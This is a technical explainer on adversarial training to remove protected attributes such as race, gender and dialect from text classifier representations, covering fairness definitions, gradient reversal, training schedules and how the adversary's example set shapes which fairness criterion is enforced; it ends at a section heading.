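# Adversarial training for fairness in text classifiers

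## Why can a text classifier treat groups differently when it is never told who they are?

A text classifier is a program that labels pieces of writing. It might sort tweets into happy and sad, flag abusive comments for a moderator, or match an online biography to a profession. The author's race, gender or age can affect the label even if nobody supplies that information, because the way people write often reveals it. Adversarial training for fairness is one attempt to prevent this. Engineers attach a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the protected attribute (the trait that should not influence the label) from the classifier's internal numbers. They then adjust the classifier so that those predictions fail.

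### The parts of a classifier

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each classifier has two parts. The encoder turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called the representation, usually written h. The task head takes h and gives a probability for each possible label Y. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), h is 300 numbers long, and no one decides in advance what any of those numbers should mean.

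A text classifier can learn to treat groups differently through its training. For each example, its cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Gradient descent reduces this loss by repeatedly working out which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss on a batch of examples, then making those changes. The corrections pass back through the task head into the encoder, so the encoder learns to pick out whatever features of the text help to predict the label. These can include hints about who the author is, because the loss does not distinguish such hints from legitimate features.

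Many experiments do not train the whole encoder. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) kept a large pretrained language network fixed and trained only a few layers on top of it. The representation is then the output of the last layer before the prediction.

### Why leaving the attribute out does not help

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", the practice of withholding the protected attribute, because other features usually allow one to predict it. They call such features redundant encodings, and ordinary prose contains many of them.

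De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration for text in *Bias in Bios*, and their dataset became a standard test for debiasing methods. They collected 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. Each one opens with a name, the words "is a" and a job title. The classifier gets everything after that first sentence and predicts which of 28 professions the person belongs to. The professions range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns in the text and treated it as binary, which they acknowledge leaves some people out.

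De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and trained a new model to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women within each profession, so that profession gave no clue. Random guessing would have scored 50%, but a model based on simple word counts scored 65.5% and a neural network 68.2%. The network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Many other words also correlate with gender to some degree, and deleting all of them would leave little to classify.

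Recent work on résumés supports this. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 neutral résumés written for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnicities and two genders, but no names. Large language models recovered ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with at least 0.911 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). The languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Redacting the language field would not necessarily prevent this. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 of their résumés an identical language line, and nine models still recovered the intended background at an average rate of 0.757. Recovery was perfect when the remaining cues were explicit, but ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 across models when the cues were faint. In both studies the researchers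 wrote the cues themselves, so the figures measure how well a model detects planted cues, not how much a typical applicant reveals. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) avoids planted cues by using German résumés that chatbots wrote from identical qualifications under different names. Gender remained recoverable after anonymization and gender-neutral rewording.

Dialect is probably the strongest of these signals. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 15 short self-introductions in two versions with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, and asked 19 language models yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models judged the African American Vernacular English version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, and its author hireable 31 points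 less often. The hireability gap is much harder to justify, because a question about professional tone is arguably in part a question about dialect. When only a first name signalled race, the models slightly favoured Black names on hireability. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. These are general-purpose models answering prompts, but classifiers trained for one task have the same problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that trained abuse detectors flag tweets in African American English more often.

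### What a skewed training set adds

A classifier uses a signal about group membership because its training set is skewed, not merely because the signal is present. Researchers often create this skew deliberately to study it.

Moji, the most common testbed for this, is a set of tweets with two labels each. The dataset's builders took the task label, happy or sad, from the emoji in each tweet, then removed the emoji. The protected label is African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). The usual version has 100,000 tweets for training, 8,000 for development and 8,000 for testing. Han and colleagues describe the training set as 40% happy AAE, 10% happy SAE, 10% sad AAE and 40% sad SAE. Half the tweets are happy and half are in AAE, so each label is balanced on its own. But a rule that used only dialect, calling every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad, would be right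 for 80% of these tweets.

That is a better score than a classifier gets on such short texts by judging sentiment alone. Elazar and Goldberg's classifier reached 67.4% on similar tweets, balanced so that dialect gave no help, and 79.5% when they skewed the data 80/20 within each sentiment class. Such a skew helps only if the classifier can detect the attribute from the text. A model trained directly to predict race from the tweets was right 83.9% of the time. A model trained to predict gender, on a different set of tweets, was right only 67.7% of the time, and an equivalent gender skew there did not improve task accuracy. When the skew does help, the classifier makes more errors on people who do not fit the pattern. It becomes more likely to label a sad tweet in AAE as happy and a happy tweet in SAE as sad.

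Race in Moji is inferred from dialect and location rather than stated by the users. The labels derive from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues gathered 59.2 million geolocated American tweets from 2013 and looked up the racial composition of the small census area each was sent from. They averaged these figures over each user's tweets and fitted a statistical model that linked words to demographic groups. A tweet's label therefore depends on where its author usually tweets from and which words it contains. Blogett and colleagues warn that many African Americans do not speak AAE and that some of its speakers are not African American, so removing "race" from a Moji classifier is closer to removing dialect. The labels are also unusually easy to predict from the text, since the text helped to produce them.

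A second set of tweets, PAN16, has labels that do not depend on wording. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes how annotators found Twitter users through public LinkedIn profiles. They took age from a birth date or the year the person started a degree, and judged gender from name and photograph, dropping unclear cases. The English part has 428 authors (Elazar and Goldberg count 436), half of them women, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Elazar and Goldberg reduced age to two groups, 18 to 34 and 35 or over. They deleted mentions of other users from the tweets and trained a classifier to predict which tweets had contained one. Their 160,000 training tweets come from only a few hundred people, so a model could learn the habits of individuals instead of general patterns related to gender or age.

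### Three definitions of a fair decision

Whether a classifier treats groups differently depends on the definition of equal treatment. Let Z be the protected attribute, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction, and let A and B be two groups.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B)

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a replacement, makes the comparison within each true class:

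P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate, the share of real positives that the classifier finds. For y = 0, it requires the same false positive rate, the share of real negatives that the classifier wrongly flags. Equal opportunity keeps the requirement for only one class, normally the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan or qualifying for a job.

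Suppose a classifier processes 100 texts from each group, and positives are more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 50 | 20 |
| Positives found | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Positive predictions | 50% | 32% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity, but it misses demographic parity by 18 points. Closing that gap by raising group B to 50 positive predictions would mean flagging 18 more texts. The classifier has missed only four real positives in group B, so at least 14 of the 18 would be false positives, and the group's false positive rate would rise from 20% to at least 37.5%.

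Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. It rules out even a perfect classifier, which here would flag 50% of one group and 20% of the other. It also permits arbitrary treatment, since a lender could choose carefully among applicants from group A, pick at random from group B, and still match the acceptance rates. Equalized odds depends on the labels being correct. If only 20 texts in group B count as positive because of past discrimination, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce that discrimination. Equalized odds also doesn't guarantee sufficiency, a further criterion that Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) list in *fairlib*, a software toolkit for comparing debiasing methods. Sufficiency fails in the table because a positive prediction is right 80% of the time for group A and 50% of the time for group B.

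Research on text mostly reports the TPR gap, the difference between groups in true positive rate, for every class. Papers often call this equal opportunity. With two classes it amounts to equalized odds, because the true positive rate for "sad" is one minus the false positive rate for "happy". In Bias in Bios, with names and pronouns left in, the word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would have seen an even smaller share of women. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not close them. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

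### Leakage is not the same as a gap

Adversarial training acts on the representation h rather than directly on these gaps. The corresponding measure is leakage, which is how well an attacker can predict the protected attribute from h, compared with chance. Researchers train the attacker, a new classifier, after the encoder is finished. If the two groups are equally large, chance is 50%, and a score of 65% on new examples indicates leakage. In a set where 80% of the happy tweets come from one group, an attacker could score 80% by detecting happiness alone, so Elazar and Goldberg train and test their attackers on balanced data. They still found information about race, gender and age in encoders trained for unrelated tasks.

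Leakage in h need not produce a TPR gap in Ŷ, because the task head reduces hundreds of numbers to a few probabilities and can give no weight to those that carry the attribute. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their classifier put weight on the word "women" even for professions with little or no gap. Chen and Xiao's models easily recovered candidates' backgrounds, but these had no detectable effect on shortlisting, and suitability scores for minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The shortlisting result is weak evidence, however, because most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so no difference could appear in their decisions. Tan and colleagues, whose résumés also varied in language, did find disparities, with an advantage for markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Recoverable information only makes a gap possible, so finding out whether one exists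 requires measuring the decisions.

If h contained no information about Z, nothing computed from h could depend on Z, and both groups would receive positive predictions at the same rate, which is demographic parity. The classifier in the table does not satisfy demographic parity, so its h must contain information about Z. An attacker who saw only the predictions and guessed group A for every positive and group B for every negative would be right for 118 of the 200 texts, or 59%, even though the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly.

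## How does an adversary remove a protected attribute during training?

Adversarial training changes the encoder while the classifier is still learning. The adversary tries to predict the protected attribute Z from the encoder's output h, and training reverses the adversary's gradient before using it to update the encoder, pushing the encoder to make Z harder to predict.

### Where the method came from

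The best-known ancestor is the generative adversarial network, a method for producing artificial images and other data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator to turn random noise into examples and a discriminator to estimate the probability that an example was real. Training improves the discriminator's estimates and changes the generator so as to make them worse. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

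p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

This equals ½ for every x only if the generated examples have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The same formula applies to an adversary in a text classifier if two equally large groups replace the real and generated examples, and h replaces x. The best possible adversary outputs 50% for every text only if h has the same distribution in both groups. Its average cross-entropy loss is then log 2, or about 0.693, the same as if it always guessed 50%.

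Gradient reversal came from domain adaptation, where a model trains on one kind of data and has to work on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) attached a classifier that predicted which of two datasets an input came from, and trained the encoder to make that classifier fail. They used a gradient reversal layer, which fits into ordinary training software. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) tried the method on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each model learned to classify sentiment from 2,000 labelled reviews of one product type and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another. The adversarial network beat a comparable ordinary one on nine of the twelve pairs of product types, but eight of those gains were half a percentage point or less.

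In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) replaced the dataset label with a protected attribute. They worked with census and hospital records rather than text, and they credit the idea of adversarial learning to a 1991 report by Schmidhuber. An encoder can defeat any adversary by outputting the same h for every input, so they also trained the encoder to produce an h that could be used to predict Y and that a decoder could use to reconstruct the input.

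Edwards and Storkey also proved that the accuracy of the best possible adversary limits the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, so decisions should be fairer when the adversary fails. For equally large groups, the gap is at most 2a − 1, where a is that accuracy. The classifier in the earlier worked example reaches this limit if h contains only its prediction, because the best adversary is then 59% accurate and the gap is 18 points. The proof assumes the adversary can represent any rule the task head might use. It also concerns the best possible adversary, and training may produce a much weaker one.

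### The three networks and what each one minimises

*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that became standard for classifiers. Beutel and colleagues describe their procedure as closely related to Edwards and Storkey's, but it has no decoder and uses gradient reversal. Its three networks are an encoder g, a task head f and an adversary a.

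h = g(x), Ŷ = f(h), Ẑ = a(h)

The adversary here reads only h, although other designs let it read the prediction as well. Beutel and colleagues train all three networks with one objective:

min [ Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + Σ L_Z(a(J_λ(g(x))), z) ]

L_Y is the loss for predicting the task label, and L_Z is the loss for predicting the protected attribute. The first sum runs over the ordinary training set. The second runs over examples with known protected attributes. This second set may be much smaller, and the engineer can choose it separately.

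J_λ is the gradient reversal layer. On the way forward it returns its input unchanged, so the adversary sees the real h. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. No ordinary function behaves like this, because a function that returns its input has a slope of 1. Ganin and Lempitsky call it a "pseudo-function" defined by two incompatible equations. The objective is therefore not a minimisation in the usual sense. Without J_λ it would be one, and the encoder would learn to make Z easier to predict. With J_λ, the three networks minimise different things:

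| Network | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Adversary a | L_Z |
| Task head f | L_Y |
| Encoder g | L_Y − λL_Z |

The same arrangement can be written as a minimax problem:

min over g and f, max over a, of L_Y − λL_Z

The encoder and task head minimise L_Y − λL_Z, where L_Y is the task loss, L_Z is the adversary's loss, and the adversary weight λ sets how much the encoder's training counts L_Z against L_Y. The adversary maximises the same quantity. It has no effect on L_Y, so for any positive λ it does this by making L_Z as small as possible. The solution is a saddle point, where no change to the adversary would raise the quantity and no change to the encoder and task head would lower it.

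Elazar and Goldberg used this objective for tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, and the task head and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer. *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) extended the objective to several protected attributes: the age, gender and location of people who wrote online reviews. Each attribute had its own adversary and weight, so the encoder minimised L_Y − λ₁L_Z₁ − λ₂L_Z₂ − ….

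### One training step

A training step with gradient reversal goes as follows, where the learning rate μ is a small number that sets the size of each change.

1. Draw a batch of texts with task labels and a batch with protected labels. They may be the same texts.
2. Run the encoder on each text to get h.
3. Run the task head and compute L_Y. Run the adversary and compute L_Z.
4. Change the task head's parameters by −μ times the gradient of L_Y.
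5. Change the adversary's parameters by −μ times the gradient of L_Z.
6. Change the encoder's parameters by −μ times (the gradient of L_Y − λ × the gradient of L_Z).

All the gradients come from the same backward pass, so each step takes little more computation than a step of ordinary training. The procedure repeats with new batches until training ends, and the engineer then discards the adversary. The deployed classifier, f(g(x)), needs only the text. Beutel and colleagues saw this as an advantage over Hardt and colleagues' correction, which adjusts finished predictions and requires knowing each person's group.

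A small example shows how the two gradients combine. Let h be a single number, currently 1, which the encoder can shift directly. The task head gives probability σ(h) to Y = 1, and the adversary gives probability σ(2h) to Z = 1. Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns any score into a probability. The text has y = 1 and z = 1, so both networks are leaning the right way, at 73.1% and 88.1%. The gradients with respect to h are:

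- task: σ(1) − 1 = −0.269
- adversary: 2 × (σ(2) − 1) = −0.238

The gradients of the classifier's loss and the adversary's loss with respect to h are −0.269 and −0.238. Both are negative, so raising h would improve both predictions. The reversal layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ, so the encoder receives −0.269 + 0.238λ. A gradient descent step moves h in the opposite direction to this sum.

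| λ | Gradient reaching the encoder | h after a step with μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.269 | 1.027 |
| 1 | −0.031 | 1.003 |
| 1.13 | about 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | +0.208 | 0.979 |

When λ is below about 1.13, the task gradient is larger than the scaled adversary gradient, so h rises, which helps the adversary as well as the task. At higher values of λ, h falls and task performance falls with it. At λ = 2, the change in h lowers the adversary's probability from 88.1% to 87.6% and the task head's from 73.1% to 72.7%. The adversary also trains on the text in this step. The gradient for its multiplier is −0.119, so the multiplier rises from 2 to 2.012, and the adversary's prediction for the same h will be slightly more confident.

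The value 1.13 applies only to this text and this adversary. If the adversary used σ(4h) instead, it would be 98.2% confident, its gradient would shrink to −0.072, and the direction would not flip until λ ≈ 3.7. Other texts in the batch also contribute gradients in other directions. For a text from the other group at h = −1, the reversed gradient raises h, so the adversary's part of the update moves the two groups toward each other.

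The conflict arises because both networks use the same number. Suppose instead that h has two numbers, both currently 1, and that the task head uses σ(h₁) while the adversary uses σ(2h₂). The encoder then receives gradients of −0.269 for h₁ and +0.238λ for h₂. For any positive λ, it raises h₁ and lowers h₂, which makes the adversary worse without hurting the task. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, but the words that reveal a group often help with the task too, so the encoder can't always separate group information from task information.

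### When to update each network

The step above updates everything at once. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated, with k discriminator updates per generator update. Ideally the discriminator would be fully retrained after each generator update, but that would take too long and would overfit a finite dataset. They used k = 1 in their experiments because it requires the least computation. Edwards and Storkey also alternated strictly between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the model.

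Neither schedule guarantees a solution. Edwards and Storkey call theirs a heuristic without a formal guarantee of convergence, and a recent survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still describes alternating gradient steps as practical methods rather than exact solvers. Training depends heavily on the adversary's accuracy. If the adversary is too accurate, its gradients are weak, as in the σ(4h) example, and if it is too inaccurate, they carry little information about where Z is encoded. Edwards and Storkey found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

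An untrained adversary has the same problem at the start of training. Ganin and Lempitsky dealt with it by raising λ gradually:

λ = 2/(1 + e^−10p) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. The weight starts at 0, reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 by the halfway point. Only the encoder's updates should use this schedule. In one formulation that Ganin and colleagues give, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ multiplies the adversary's loss. This leaves the encoder's update the same but also shrinks the adversary's steps. At λ = 0.001, the adversary would learn a thousand times more slowly under plain gradient descent. They avoided this in their image experiments by fixing the weight at 1 in the adversary's updates.

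A more drastic version trains the classifier before introducing the adversary. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) wanted to identify a writer's native language from English prose without relying on topic, since a classifier easily learns to predict Swedish when a text mentions Sweden. They first trained the encoder and task head alone until the loss stopped improving. Then they froze both and trained the adversary to predict the topic. Next, they froze the adversary and trained the encoder against it. They repeated these last two phases.

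Kumar and colleagues found that the adversary's output was uninformative after each encoder phase, but that the adversary predicted the topics accurately again once they retrained it. The encoder had only changed how it represented the topics. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary in each round, kept all the old ones, and picked one at random at every encoder step, so that a change that defeated only the latest adversary was not enough.

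On essays by speakers of 11 languages, this procedure reached 61.9% accuracy, while gradient reversal with λ = 0.2 reached 12.7%, barely above the 9.1% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that reversal itself caused the failure, because the two procedures also differed in pre-training and in the number of adversaries. Reversal has trained usable classifiers elsewhere, including those of Elazar and Goldberg. They also tried delaying the adversary's influence on the encoder and restarting the adversary at intervals, but neither improved on simpler changes such as a larger adversary.

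### Training the encoder toward a 50% output

The procedure of Kumar and colleagues also replaces gradient reversal. Their encoder doesn't maximise the adversary's loss. It minimises the cross-entropy between the adversary's output and a uniform distribution, which for two groups means a target of 50% for each. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, adapted this for classifiers that wrongly flag tweets in African American English. After pre-training, their encoder and task head minimise

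α × L_Y + (1 − α) × L(adversary's output, 0.5)

With α set to 0.05, the adversary's term has 19 times the weight of the task loss. This ratio isn't comparable with λ = 19 under gradient reversal, because the two losses produce gradients of different sizes.

There is a third option, which comes from generative adversarial networks. The encoder can minimise the adversary's loss on swapped labels, as if each text came from the other group. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the purpose is to keep the gradient strong when the adversary is confidently right, which is when plain reversal gives the weakest one. The three options can be compared by how hard each pushes down the adversary's score for the correct group, before any weighting:

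| Adversary's probability for the correct group | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

When the adversary gives each group a probability of 50%, it has learned nothing about the text's group, so the encoder should stop pushing its output further. Training the encoder toward a 50% target does stop there, but gradient reversal continues, and pushes harder as the adversary becomes more wrong. In the two-number example, with the adversary held fixed, gradient reversal would push h₂ past 0 and keep lowering it.

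An adversary that is confidently wrong still reveals the attribute. If there are two groups and the adversary gives the correct one a probability of 1% for every text, its average loss is 4.6, far above the 0.693 of a coin toss. An encoder trained to maximize that loss is rewarded for this result, even though reversing the adversary's answers would identify every author's group correctly. If the encoder is instead trained to bring that probability to 50%, the gradient changes sign below 50% and pushes the probability back up.

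A perfectly trained adversary could not stay wrong in this way, because it would reverse its answers, but in practice the adversary always lags behind the encoder. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, point out that swapped labels can cause endless oscillation when the representations of both groups are changing. The encoder moves the groups until the adversary is wrong, the adversary reverses its predictions, and the process repeats. Swapped labels suit a generator better because the real data it has to match stay fixed, whereas a fairness encoder moves both groups. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried swapped labels and found no significant improvement over gradient reversal.

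*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) studied the instability of adversarial training in a model where the encoder, task head and adversary had one parameter each. With the task head fixed at zero, gradient reversal made the encoder and adversary circle the solution. Both networks converged when the encoder instead maximised the entropy of the adversary's output, which measures uncertainty and is highest when the adversary predicts 50%. With a differently shaped adversary, both methods converged, so gradient reversal doesn't always fail, even in a model this small.

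The difference also appeared in Roy and Boddeti's tests on real images. They trained encoders to recognise 38 people's faces while removing the lighting direction, which had five possible values. Both methods identified 89% of the faces correctly. A fresh attacker recovered the lighting direction 57% of the time from the encoder trained against the adversary's loss and 40% of the time from the one trained with entropy, still about twice the 20% expected from guessing.

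Training toward uncertainty also lets the encoder learn from texts without protected labels, because the encoder's loss no longer contains the true value of Z. Only the adversary needs those labels. The 50% target assumes that the two groups are equally common in the adversary's data. If 80% of the texts came from one group, an adversary with no information about a text would give that group a probability of 80%, and that would be the right target.

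## Which examples should the adversary be trained on, and how many?

Labels for protected attributes are often scarce, so the adversary may have to learn from far fewer examples than the task head. Beutel and colleagues devoted most of their 2017 paper to the adversary's examples, a set they call S. They argued that the task labels in S determine which definition of fairness the adversary enforces. They tested this argument, and also how large S has to be and whether it should contain equal numbers from each group.

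### One class or both

Their example is a classifier that predicts whether content is dangerous, with the topic as the protected attribute Z. Suppose S contains both dangerous and harmless content. To fully defeat the adversary, the encoder must produce an h that carries no information about the topic. The predictions then satisfy demographic parity, meaning the classifier flags the same share of content on every topic.

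If S contains only harmless content, the adversary never receives a dangerous text, so the encoder is not penalized when h reveals the topic of one. Beutel and colleagues point out that the encoder can then keep features that signal danger within a single topic, such as particular slurs. Among harmless texts, h must still be independent of the topic, so the classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless content on every topic. Because Beutel and colleagues label harmless content Y = 1, this is equal opportunity for that class. If the adversary is trained only on dangerous content, the classifier catches the same share of dangerous content on every topic, but its false alarm rates may differ between topics.

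The choice of examples matters in practice for abuse detectors like those Davidson and colleagues studied, which flag tweets in African American English more often. If the concern is harmless tweets being wrongly flagged, training the adversary only on harmless tweets targets that error and leaves the encoder free to recognise insults that occur in only one dialect.

Beutel and colleagues describe h as "uncorrelated" with Z, but their argument requires full independence. Suppose h is a single number with the same average in both groups and a wider spread in one of them. Its correlation with group membership is zero, yet a classifier with a high threshold would flag a larger share of the group with the wider spread. A linear adversary would miss this difference, though one with a hidden layer could detect it.

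### What a balanced set enforces

The argument for demographic parity also depends on how S combines the two labels. Let t be a group's true positive rate, f its false positive rate, and p the share of that group's examples in S that are truly positive. Within S, group A receives positive predictions at the rate

p_A t_A + (1 − p_A) f_A

If the best possible adversary can't tell the groups apart, this must equal the same expression for group B. When S is a random sample of the population, p_A and p_B are the real base rates, and the condition is demographic parity. When S contains equal numbers of all four combinations of Y and Z, both shares are ½ and the condition becomes

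t_A + f_A = t_B + f_B

In a set like this, Y and Z are independent, so even the true label doesn't help predict the group. A perfect classifier has t = 1 and f = 0 for everyone and passes. It would still violate demographic parity in a population where the groups have different base rates.

The classifier in the earlier worked example found 80% of the real positives and wrongly flagged 20% of the real negatives in both groups, while positives were more common in group A. If h contained only its prediction, the four possible versions of S would give these results:

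| Examples in S | What must match between groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Rate of positive predictions | 50% | 32% |
| Equal numbers of all four combinations | True positive rate + false positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| Positives only | True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Negatives only | False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

Only the random sample would give the adversary anything to learn, so a fully balanced S doesn't push the classifier toward demographic parity in the population, even though S includes both classes.

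It also doesn't guarantee equalized odds. Suppose a classifier has t = 90% and f = 10% for group A, and t = 80% and f = 20% for group B. Because t + f is 100% for both groups, an adversary that receives only the prediction learns nothing about group membership, yet the classifier has twice the error rate on group B. A real h contains more than the prediction, which makes the condition harder to satisfy, but group differences in one class can still cancel out those in the other. An engineer can prevent this by also giving the adversary the true label.

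Balancing Y and Z separately is not enough either. The Moji training set is balanced in this way, but 80% of its tweets in African American English (AAE) are happy, against 20% of those in Standard American English (SAE). If h contained a perfect prediction of sentiment and nothing else, an adversary trained on these tweets would identify the dialect 80% of the time. The encoder could reduce that figure only by making h less informative about sentiment or by treating the dialects differently. Equal error rates in both dialects would require

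0.8t + 0.2f = 0.2t + 0.8f

and this holds only when t = f, which means the predictions have nothing to do with sentiment.

### The census experiment

Beutel and colleagues tested their argument on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records stored as tables rather than text. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is gender. Men make up 67% of the data, and 30.6% of them earn more than $50,000. Women make up only 15% of all the people who earn that much, which implies that about 11% of the women do.

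The encoder was a single hidden layer of 128 units. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using 32 examples for the task head and 32 for the adversary. These came from separate streams so that the researchers could vary one without the other. They tried S with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people, and used 2,000 when they weren't testing size. S had either equal numbers of men and women or the same gender mix as the full data, and it contained only low earners, only high earners, or half of each. They repeated every setting 10 times, tried a range of adversary weights, and tested on 8,140 people. They set each classifier's threshold so that its overall share of high-income predictions matched the training data.

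Without an adversary, the classifier's accuracy was 0.8233. The parity gap, the difference between men and women in the rate of high-income predictions, was 0.1911. The share of people labelled correctly differed between men and women by 0.1076 among those with low incomes and by 0.0589 among those with high incomes.

The parity gap is almost the same as the real difference of about 0.20 in the data, so removing it would require systematically wrong predictions. If the overall share of high-income predictions stayed fixed at about 24%, parity would require that same share for each gender. Reaching it from perfectly accurate predictions would mean mislabeling about 9% of people.

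As Beutel and colleagues expected, an adversary trained on high earners did most to close the gap among high earners, and the same held for low earners. An adversary trained on both improved all three fairness measures.

The improvement in the parity gap isn't good evidence that this last adversary enforces demographic parity. Beutel and colleagues do not say whether the four combinations of gender and income were equally common in S. If they were, the adversary's condition concerned t + f and not the rate of positive predictions in the population. The parity gap would have narrowed anyway as the error rates became more equal. When both groups have the same t and f, the parity gap is

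(p_A − p_B)(t − f)

where p_A and p_B are now the population base rates. The baseline's accuracy and threshold imply that false positives and false negatives each made up about 9% of all predictions, which gives t ≈ 0.63 and f ≈ 0.12. If men and women had both had these rates, the parity gap would have fallen from 0.19 to about 0.10. Any loss of accuracy that brought t and f closer together would have reduced it further.

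All the fairness gaps narrowed more when S had equal numbers of men and women than when it had the natural mix, and results were more consistent across runs. Accuracy also fell more. Beutel and colleagues call the distribution over the protected attribute "crucially important" to the adversary's performance.

Their theory does not explain why. An encoder that completely defeats the adversary must give h the same distribution in both groups, however common each group is, so balance must affect how close training gets to that point. Imbalance may weaken the gradient. If the adversary has learned only how common the groups are, and one group makes up a share q of the examples, each group's total contribution to the gradient is proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.05 for a 95/5 split. But it is 0.22 for Adult's 67/33 split, so the weaker gradient can explain only a small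 part of the result. Some of the advantage may come from trading accuracy for fairness, as a higher adversary weight would. Comparing balanced and unbalanced sets at equal accuracy would help settle this.

The most encouraging result was that 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough for a significant effect on fairness in most settings. The effect was still strong in a less favourable case that Beutel and colleagues chose to report, where S contained only low earners, half of them women.

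Over 100,000 steps, the adversary receives 3.2 million examples, so each of the 500 people appears 6,400 times, while each person in the main training set appears about 100 times. The adversary can then memorise individuals instead of learning what distinguishes men from women, and the encoder would respond to accidental details about those people. This is probably a greater danger with a large text encoder than with a small network and a few census fields.

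### What balance costs

A balanced set of 500 examples can require far more than 500 labels. Beutel and colleagues mention a protected group that makes up 5% of the data. An engineer sampling at random would have to label about 5,000 examples to find 250 of its members. Rare combinations of gender and income make this worse. High-earning women are about 3.6% of the people in Adult, so a random sample of 500 contains only about 18 of them. To get 125 people in each of the four combinations, an engineer would have to ask roughly 830 high earners their gender, or question roughly 3,500 people if their incomes were also unknown.

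Weighting can balance the groups without discarding examples from the larger one. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) averages the adversary's error within each group and adds the averages, so both groups count equally whatever their size. Each group keeps its own mix of task labels, so the target is still demographic parity. For equalized odds, the paper averages the error within each combination of group and task label instead, and the adversary also receives the task label.

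Weighting cannot make up for missing information, however. If one group makes up 5% of the examples, weighting the groups equally makes each of its texts count as much as 19 from the other group, so a few unusual texts can dominate the gradient. With random batches of 32 texts, about one in five would contain none from the smaller group. Drawing half of every batch from each group prevents this, but it repeats the same few texts more often.

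### How few labels are enough for text

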